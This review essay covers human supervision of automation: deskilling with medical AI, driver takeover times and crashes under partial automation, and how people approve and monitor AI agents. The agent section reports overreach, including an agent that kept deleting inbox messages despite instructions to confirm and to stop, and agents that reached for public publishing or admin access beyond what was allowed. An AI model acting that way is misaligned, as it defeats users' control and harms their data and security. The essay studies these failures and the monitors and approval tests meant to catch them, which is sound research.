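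Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Doctors who had become less careful could recover much faster than those who had lost a skill.

A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre, where half the examination rooms had AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors it followed might have improved more without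 it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Neither study can separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. A randomised experiment could, and the US Veterans Health Administration came close to running one. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 of the agency's facilities received AI and 97 did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Turning off the AI at the 42 facilities for a few weeks would have shown whether their doctors had become worse at working without it than doctors at the other 97. The study didn't do this, and the agency has since decided to buy AI for every facility, which will eliminate the comparison group.

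How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, but the loss of skill lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Overall detection would then improve only if the AI were on for more than 60% of examinations.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for trainees who fail to develop a skill because AI does the difficult thinking for them. Bainbridge anticipated this in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants. She warned that later generations would lack these operators' skills.

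Never-skilling is harder to detect than loss of skill. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's score with that doctor's earlier scores, but a trainee has no earlier scores, so the hospital would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

In a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers completed a task with an unfamiliar programming library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. Those who had used AI had particular trouble identifying coding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, and that using it did not save a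 significant amount of time. The library was new to the developers, so the lower scores reflect a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

The design of the assistance can also affect how well people perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved high-school students' performance during mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutoring version that gave more structured support largely prevented this harm.

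Other experiments tested skills that people already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic during a brief experiment, so reduced effort is a better explanation than lost skill. The same may be true of the Polish doctors.

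The evidence from less controlled studies is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found neither a later loss of skill nor any learning. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and reported a loss of skill, but it relied on their confidence in their abilities, which can fall while skill stays the same.

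None of these experiments followed professionals for years, which is the period that Bainbridge's argument is about.

### Practice, simulators and rotation

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, better technology meant many complications no longer required open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows a limit to Bainbridge's argument, because losing a skill is dangerous only if people may still need it.

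Where operators lose skill, the obvious remedy is for them to do the job by hand sometimes. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. Operators may be keener on this than their managers. She knew of one automated plant where management had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual.

Manual practice has to include the skills that fade. If Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who flies by hand while following a computer's route is practising the skill that lasts best, and it would be more useful to practise working out the aircraft's position and diagnosing faults. People also tend to practise in easy conditions, for good reason, so they get little experience of the situations in which they are likely to have to take over from the automation.

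Simulators can provide those cases safely. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults. The main weakness of simulator training is that it is infrequent. A session every six months may be enough to preserve hand-eye skills but not diagnostic skills, which people could practise more often with simple exercises on an ordinary computer.

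Hospitals could also test doctors periodically without AI, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes, to find out who needs practice. The tests should use comparable cases. Doctors are likely to use AI more on difficult cases, so simply comparing their everyday results with and without it could make AI look more harmful than it is.

Rotating people off a monitoring job every half-hour should limit the decline in attention, but each newcomer has to learn what is going on. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. If each person arrives 15 minutes early and then monitors for 30, the plant needs 50% more staff time, and the newcomer has already been watching for 15 minutes when the shift begins.

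Rotating people between automated and manual jobs over weeks or months would protect their skills better. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI for one week in every four, for example, though they could then miss growths that the AI would have caught. Rotation becomes impossible once an organisation has automated every job and has nobody left who can teach the manual version.

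## Automation used by the public

Someone who has just bought a car that steers itself on the motorway is supervising automation, as pilots and doctors do, but usually without any training for it. An airline can send its pilots back to the simulator, and a hospital can tell its doctors to work without AI for a week, but nobody can impose similar measures on these drivers.

Janssen and colleagues searched fifty years of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* for articles with "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords, and 218 of 3,249 articles matched. They read the titles and abstracts in order of publication and saw research shift towards safety-critical settings, towards machines that sense and act in the physical world, and towards users who are not professionals, all of which apply to automated cars.

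The matching articles made up about 4% of the journal in the 1970s, 12% in the 1980s and between 5% and 7% in each decade since. Because their share did not rise steadily, the evidence for the three shifts is a change in the articles' topics, which Janssen and colleagues judged by reading and did not count. They acknowledge that this was subjective and that a keyword search returns some irrelevant articles and misses relevant ones, such as a study of cruise control that uses none of the three words. A search of an aviation journal could also have produced a different history.

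### Users nobody selected or trained

Most of the remedies for automation's problems came from workplaces where an employer chooses the operators and can tell them what to do. Few of these remedies work in the same way in a private car:

| Remedy | In an airline | In a private car |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A course on the aircraft type and regular simulator sessions | A manual, which the driver may not read |
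| Experience of failures | Instructors stage them safely | The first one may happen on the road |
| A second person | A co-pilot with set duties | Perhaps a passenger, who may be asleep |
| Rules for using automation | The airline writes them and checks | The driver decides |
| Fitness for the job | Medical checks and limits on working hours | Drivers mostly judge their own tiredness |

Misunderstandings are harder to correct when automation has many users. An airline with 2,000 pilots can use the simulator to find the 1% who misunderstand a mode, and retrain those 20 people. If 1% of drivers misunderstand a system in a million cars, that is 10,000 people, and the manufacturer doesn't know who they are. Some will have borrowed or rented the car, or bought it second-hand. A software update can also change how the car behaves overnight.

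Janssen and colleagues add that the public uses automation in a wider range of situations than professionals do, which makes its failures harder to predict. Drivers also tend to have less time to respond than pilots. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea, whereas a driver may have a few seconds.

Remedies built into the machine transfer better to public use than those that depend on an employer. For example, a car can block automatic steering from being switched on in a town, even if the driver knows little about the system's limits.

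### The SAE levels

The car industry describes driving automation using six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. They are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, and they mainly specify what the driver still has to do:

| SAE level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
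| 2 (partial) | Controls both | Watches the road and corrects the car at any moment |
| 3 (conditional) | Drives by itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 (high) | Drives by itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 (full) | Drives by itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The largest change for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. A driver who reads a message is neglecting the job at Level 2 but using the system as intended at Level 3. Mostafavi et al. call Level 3 a fundamental tension, because the driver may do other things yet has to stay ready to take over within a limited time. Their commercial examples are Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot.

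A car's automation level doesn't measure how well it drives. A Level 2 car might steer faultlessly for hours, but its driver is still responsible for noticing when it makes a mistake. The better such a car gets, the less reason its driver has to watch the road, and complacency develops the same way in other jobs.

### What drivers do when the car steers

Early evidence suggested that automating both steering and speed made driving much easier. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of drivers using different levels of automation. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car controlled both speed and steering. When experimenters gave them tasks on a screen in the car, drivers with adaptive cruise control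 completed 12% more than manual drivers, and those whose car also steered completed 161% more than manual drivers.

Steering explains much of this gap. People who steer by hand have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds, so adaptive cruise control leaves them little time to look elsewhere. Once the car steers as well, they can look away for longer. De Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve drivers' situation awareness when they had a reason to look for objects around them, but worsened it when they did something unrelated to driving.

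Their "highly automated" category included any system that controlled both speed and steering, so it mixed drivers who had to watch the road with drivers who didn't. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, compared only Level 2 with manual driving. They pooled 41 studies of 1,482 people, 19 of them on real roads. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

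| Outcome | With Level 2 automation |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower (not significant) |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more |
| Other activities, in simulators | 0.76 more |
| Other activities, on real roads | 0.11 more (not significant) |

Supervising a Level 2 car is not reliably easier than driving it, and the result depends on how researchers measured workload. Drivers reported clearly less workload with automation when they had a second task to do both with and without it, but not when they only had to drive. Their reactions to test signals were slightly worse with automation, which could mean either that supervising the car was demanding or that they were less alert. Physiological measures showed no difference.

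The evidence that drivers look away more is stronger, because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results for workload and other activities but not in those for gaze. The large effect on other activities in simulators came from only three samples, and drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger. But the road studies may understate the problem, because several of them found that it was worse among people who were familiar with the system. In one study of 32 drivers, those with experience of Level 2 did more unrelated things while using it than while driving manually, although the group as a whole did not.

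Drivers can sometimes look away from the road safely. Guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for screens in cars limit glances away from the road to 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total per task. At 110 km/h, a car travels 61 metres in 2 seconds.

### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car signals the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, to the driver's first use of the brake, steering wheel or a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

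Such a wide range partly reflects what the experimenters asked for. Drivers took nearly 20 seconds in an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
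| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The last figure comes from only a few studies, but it is plausible, because someone reading a book can't see a light on the dashboard. The effect of practice is a problem for the public, because a car owner's first takeover may be a real one and the next may come months later, whereas a study participant gets a second attempt within the hour.

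Drivers who quickly take back control from an automated car don't necessarily do it well. Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies and, according to NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more wandering within the lane. Some drivers may have grabbed the wheel before they understood the situation, and others may have faced more urgent hazards.

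Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also point out that averages conceal the drivers most likely to crash. For example, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that older drivers who had been reading needed an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% would need more than 7 seconds, a warning time that many experiments use. With 10 seconds' warning, about 1% would still be too late. These drivers would also need time to steer or brake after their first response.

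Liang and colleagues found that researchers had recommended warning times of anything from 5 to 15 seconds. They suggest that the car should instead predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time available = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. Drivers may treat a warning that comes too early as a false alarm, so the buffer shouldn't simply be as long as possible. The formula also works only when the car can foresee the problem, and the car can't give 10 seconds' warning of a tyre that falls off the lorry in front.

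Almost all the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues report a separate analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, in which average response times for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These takeovers occurred while companies were testing prototypes in California with trained drivers whose job was to watch the car. The results show how fast people can respond in good conditions, but they don't show how fast a car's owner would respond after half an hour of looking at a phone.

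### What crash investigations found

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a lorry that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. He would have had at least 10 seconds to see the lorry. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting the car's driver disengage for so long.

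A second driver died in 2018, when Autopilot steered a Model X into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. He had told his family that the car had veered towards the same place before, but he was probably playing a game on his phone when it crashed. Drivers can be inattentive even when they know about a system's limits.

Training does not reliably keep people attentive while they supervise automation. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator Uber paid to watch the road was looking at her phone. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

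NHTSA reviewed hundreds of Autopilot crashes in an investigation it closed in 2024. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least 5 seconds before the collision, and in 19 of those, at least 10 seconds before. Five seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments. Many of these drivers therefore seem to have been too inattentive to start taking over, a problem that faster reactions wouldn't have fixed. But investigators study only crashes that happened, so they can't tell how many the automation prevented.

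### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Comparing crashes per mile with a car's automation on and off can be misleading, because people mostly use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether the automation is on or off. If 90% of automated miles and 50% of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 1.2 crashes per million automated miles and 2 per million manual miles, so the automation will look 40% safer even though it prevented no crashes.

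Insurance claims data avoid part of this problem because researchers can compare cars with and without the equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found early evidence that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but called for more research. HLDI also found, according to CleanTechnica (2024), that BMWs and Minis with adaptive cruise control and other safety features had 25% fewer property damage claims, but that adding Level 2 automation brought no further significant reduction.

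The claims did not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on, so the many minor collisions in towns could have hidden any benefit on motorways. As Automotive Dive explains, a later study dealt with the second problem by using police reports, which record the road the car was on.

That study, *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), compared rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile among BMWs from 2013–2017 and among Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 with different driver-assistance systems. On motorways and similar roads, BMWs with Level 2 automation did not crash significantly less often than those with only lane-departure prevention. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did crash less often than those with simpler safety systems. But they also crashed less often on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used ProPILOT Assist, so something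 else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which did this research, concluded there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) quotes its president, David Harkey, calling it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is a fair summary of the evidence for these cars, but the study covers only two manufacturers' early systems, and the lack of a significant reduction in crashes doesn't prove that the systems have no benefit. The study also doesn't support the idea that partial automation has made these cars more dangerous overall. Newer systems steer better and are used on more roads, so their effect on safety could be better or worse.

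### Driver monitoring and product names

A car can monitor its driver in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column can detect the small forces from the driver's hands, or a camera can track the driver's head and eyes. Someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention. A camera can detect that the driver is looking at the phone, but it can't measure whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. Liang and colleagues also note that cameras work less well in poor light or when their view is obstructed.

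The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, including how they monitor drivers and what they do if a driver doesn't respond. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings measure how well a design meets the institute's criteria, and nobody has shown how many crashes a better rating prevents.

Reminders change how drivers behave. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds. But touching the wheel is enough to stop these reminders, so drivers can learn to stop them without paying more attention to the road.

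Regulators have had similar doubts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings through a software update. The following April, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

A system's name can mislead people about what it can do before they use it. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". At most 33% thought so for any of the four other names, including "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. Most respondents did not own these cars, so the survey measured what the names suggest to the public, not how experienced owners behave.

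NHTSA also warned in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driving systems misleadingly. Changing a name is easy and worth doing, but it might not have helped the driver in Mountain View, who had much better information about his car than its name.

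### Automation in the office

Many more people encounter automation in office software that approves expenses, sorts applications or pays invoices. Vu and colleagues question how far lessons from emergencies apply to this kind of work, but they adopt the field's idea that a company should study how automation affects people once it is running. They also use the earlier research to suggest how staff might perceive automation and work with it.

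An invented example shows which findings are likely to carry over. A program pays 2,000 invoices a week, misreads 20 of them and sends 100 doubtful ones to a clerk. If those 100 include 15 of the misread invoices, the clerk can correct them, but the other five lead to wrong payments.

Takeover time hardly matters here, because the clerk has days to act and the company can often get its money back. Complacency is more of a problem, since 85 of the 100 invoices the clerk checks are fine and the next one probably will be too. The five invoices that the program pays wrongly each week are also harder to notice than a car leaving its lane. If the clerk checked 50 of the other 1,900 invoices at random each week, they would find a wrong payment only about once every seven or eight weeks, and the program would make nearly 40 in that time.

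## AI systems that plan and act for themselves

A conventional program that pays invoices follows rules that someone wrote for it. An AI agent uses a language model to choose the steps towards a goal, and carries them out with tools such as email and a web browser. If a clerk tells an agent to sort out the overdue invoices, it might pay some, query others, or write a script that changes every supplier's payment terms. The clerk chose none of these steps and may not have thought of them.

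Endsley's 2017 paper *From Here to Autonomy* uses "autonomy" for systems like this, which can respond to situations their designers did not program or anticipate. Autonomy differs from a high level of automation. An airbag has full authority to act but can do only one thing, while an agent with little authority, which must wait for approval before every step, can still have great freedom in what it proposes. If the agent and the old invoice program both wait for the clerk's approval, both are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even though the agent has much more freedom in what it proposes.

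*A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI agents with the "static and predictable systems" that human factors traditionally studied, and suggests that the field may have to revise its methods. The difference is one of degree, since pilots often found flight management systems unpredictable too, though engineers could at least list every mode.

### The automation conundrum

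Endsley's paper also describes what she calls the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over when it fails. Yet designers still need those people until the system can work without any help.

Whether an improvement is still worthwhile depends on how fast the supervisor's performance declines. Here are some invented numbers for three versions of an agent:

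| Errors per 1,000 tasks | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |

The second version makes half as many errors as the first but does more damage, because its supervisor checks less. The third is so reliable that it does the least damage even with a poor supervisor. The most damaging agent may therefore be one that is reliable enough for people to stop checking it but still makes too many errors to work unchecked. The actual relationship between reliability and damage would be hard to measure, since the models, the tasks and the users all change within months.

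Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, repeat the usual advice to keep people involved in decisions if they may have to correct the AI. But they point out that when an organisation needs to do a task on a much larger scale, the AI will have to handle some cases without a person, and scale is often the reason for using an agent.

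The conundrum matters less when people can undo mistakes. A developer can often restore yesterday's version of the code, so noticing an error a day late may do little harm, but the clerk can't take back an email sent to every supplier.

### Teammates or tools

If supervisors lose track of capable systems, designers could try to make the systems keep people informed, as a good colleague would. A US National Academies committee chaired by Endsley examined this idea in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The committee saw value in treating people and AI as a team, because this draws attention to how they communicate and coordinate. It also said that the person should generally be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons.

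The emergency on Qantas flight 32 shows how better coordination between crew and software might help. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010. For more than 90 minutes, the crew went through many alerts, often with instructions to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. They found a workable plan only when they set the alerts aside and asked which systems still worked. A human colleague might have suggested this, but the alerting software couldn't adapt its instructions to the situation.

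Experiments on "teaming" don't always compare teammates with tools. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 41 people identify soldiers with the help of four simulated drones. The drones had names, and one message read "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY". But the four conditions correspond to levels 1, 4, 5 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, so the experiment varied the drones' authority and can't show whether people work better with a teammate than with a tool. A direct test would keep the drones' behaviour the same and change only how they were presented.

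In 2022, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of human-autonomy teams. Teams with an autonomous member tended to do worse than all-human teams, though the agents in these studies were much less capable than current ones.

Critics object to the idea of machines as teammates. Shneiderman is concerned about responsibility, and Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that teammates need.

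Supporters and critics of treating AI as a teammate both want a system that shows what it is doing, reports when it is stuck and accepts correction. Designers can provide this without calling the system a teammate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about names, personalities and blame. The critics seem to have the better case on these points, because a language model's fluent sentences already encourage people to treat it as a colleague.

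### What is different about AI agents

Pilots select an autopilot's mode with a switch and the software enforces it, but users instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, which the software may not enforce. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

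Nobody can list all of an agent's modes, because its behaviour depends on its instructions and on the files and web pages it reads. But it may have a few conventional modes that control permissions. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier program, rather than the user, checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Some of the user's own permission rules also stop applying in auto mode. Because the mode can change without the user doing anything, mode confusion is still possible.

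An agent's errors can look like sensible ways to finish the job. In one case at Anthropic, the agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The company says auto mode blocked both actions. A tired reviewer could easily have approved them, because each would have completed the task.

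Agents also work unattended, though usually not for long. According to Anthropic, half of Claude Code's turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Many researchers now run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work. As with earlier machines, one person can supervise only a limited number of agents, but here the supervisor also has to check what each one produced.

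Checking an agent's work can take longer than the agent took to do it. An air traffic controller can judge a conflict warning by looking at two aircraft on a screen. Someone reviewing code that an agent may have written in a minute has to work out what it does, what it was supposed to do and what else it might break.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company had to plant a dangerous command to find out whether people were checking.

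In one test, 1,053 paid testers used an AI agent for coding, and in each session the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results come from a company testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, so the 89% hit rate is not enough to judge how well it distinguishes unsafe commands from safe ones.

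People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. For another, a model reviewed the actions. A third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

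Standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup was counted.

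People who judged every action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies involved different kinds of actions, and problems were also more frequent in Yan's, where nearly two in five actions deserved rejection. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real use is more like Anthropic's test, so laboratory studies with frequent problems probably make human approval look more effective than it is.

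Some users turn off approval requests altogether with "YOLO mode", a setting that allows every action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damage. In 80 of these, the actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. More requests therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent damage, although the reports don't measure how often it occurs.

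### Interrupting and correcting agents

Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent's work as it happened, and some reviewed the results. They checked more when a task was important and less when they trusted the agent or were short of time. They could judge what they saw, such as changed files and logs, but were unsure what else the agent was doing.

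As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions to watching for problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures come from Anthropic's data, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

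This doesn't look like simple complacency, since complacent users should interrupt less. But experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction even from someone paying less attention. The data also don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

Agents still need a lot of help with long tasks. Among the OpenAI researchers' tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, and that the company estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The company measured this with an AI classifier, and an intervention could be anything from fixing a serious mistake to changing one's mind. The figure suggests that these supervisors were contributing to the work, unlike a pilot watching an autopilot that never needs help.

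### Reviewing finished work

At software companies, a developer traditionally submits a code change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

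By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute less than this to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 46%, and they caution that developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much. The effect on reviewers was large in any case:

| | Before | April 2026 |
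|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds (21% of 3.1 is about 0.65, compared with 0.39 before), so the total amount of careful reviewing did not fall. The number that received no comment quadrupled. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

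The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught problems that people no longer looked for, or the human reviews had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show whether quality is declining more slowly.

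### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two combined. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. It did worse mainly on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments tested these. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

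Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That doesn't follow, because the comparison is with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, and not with how the combination did before. Suppose people get 75 cases in 100 right, an AI gets 70 and together they get 80. If a new AI gets 90 and together they get 85, the combination no longer beats the AI alone, but it gets five more cases right than before.

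The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. Later results suggest that people can add very little when the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone diagnosed cases better than doctors did with its help. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but people would have had to review every command.

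In the OpenAI figures, by contrast, people were still correcting agents on long research tasks. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of problem. Recognising a dangerous command is a narrow task that a classifier can repeat hundreds of times without fatigue, while noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question requires knowing what the researcher wanted. People's limited attention would be better used on the second kind. Users reject a much larger share of plans than of single commands, which suggests that they already do this to some extent.

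### Older findings that researchers have tested on agents

Researchers have so far tested only some of the classic findings on AI agents:

| Earlier finding | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| People check less as uneventful work continues | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
| Frequent needless warnings weaken responses | Users approve most requests or switch them off, but no experiment here varied how often they appeared |
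| Dependence changes with experience | Experienced users approve less and interrupt more |
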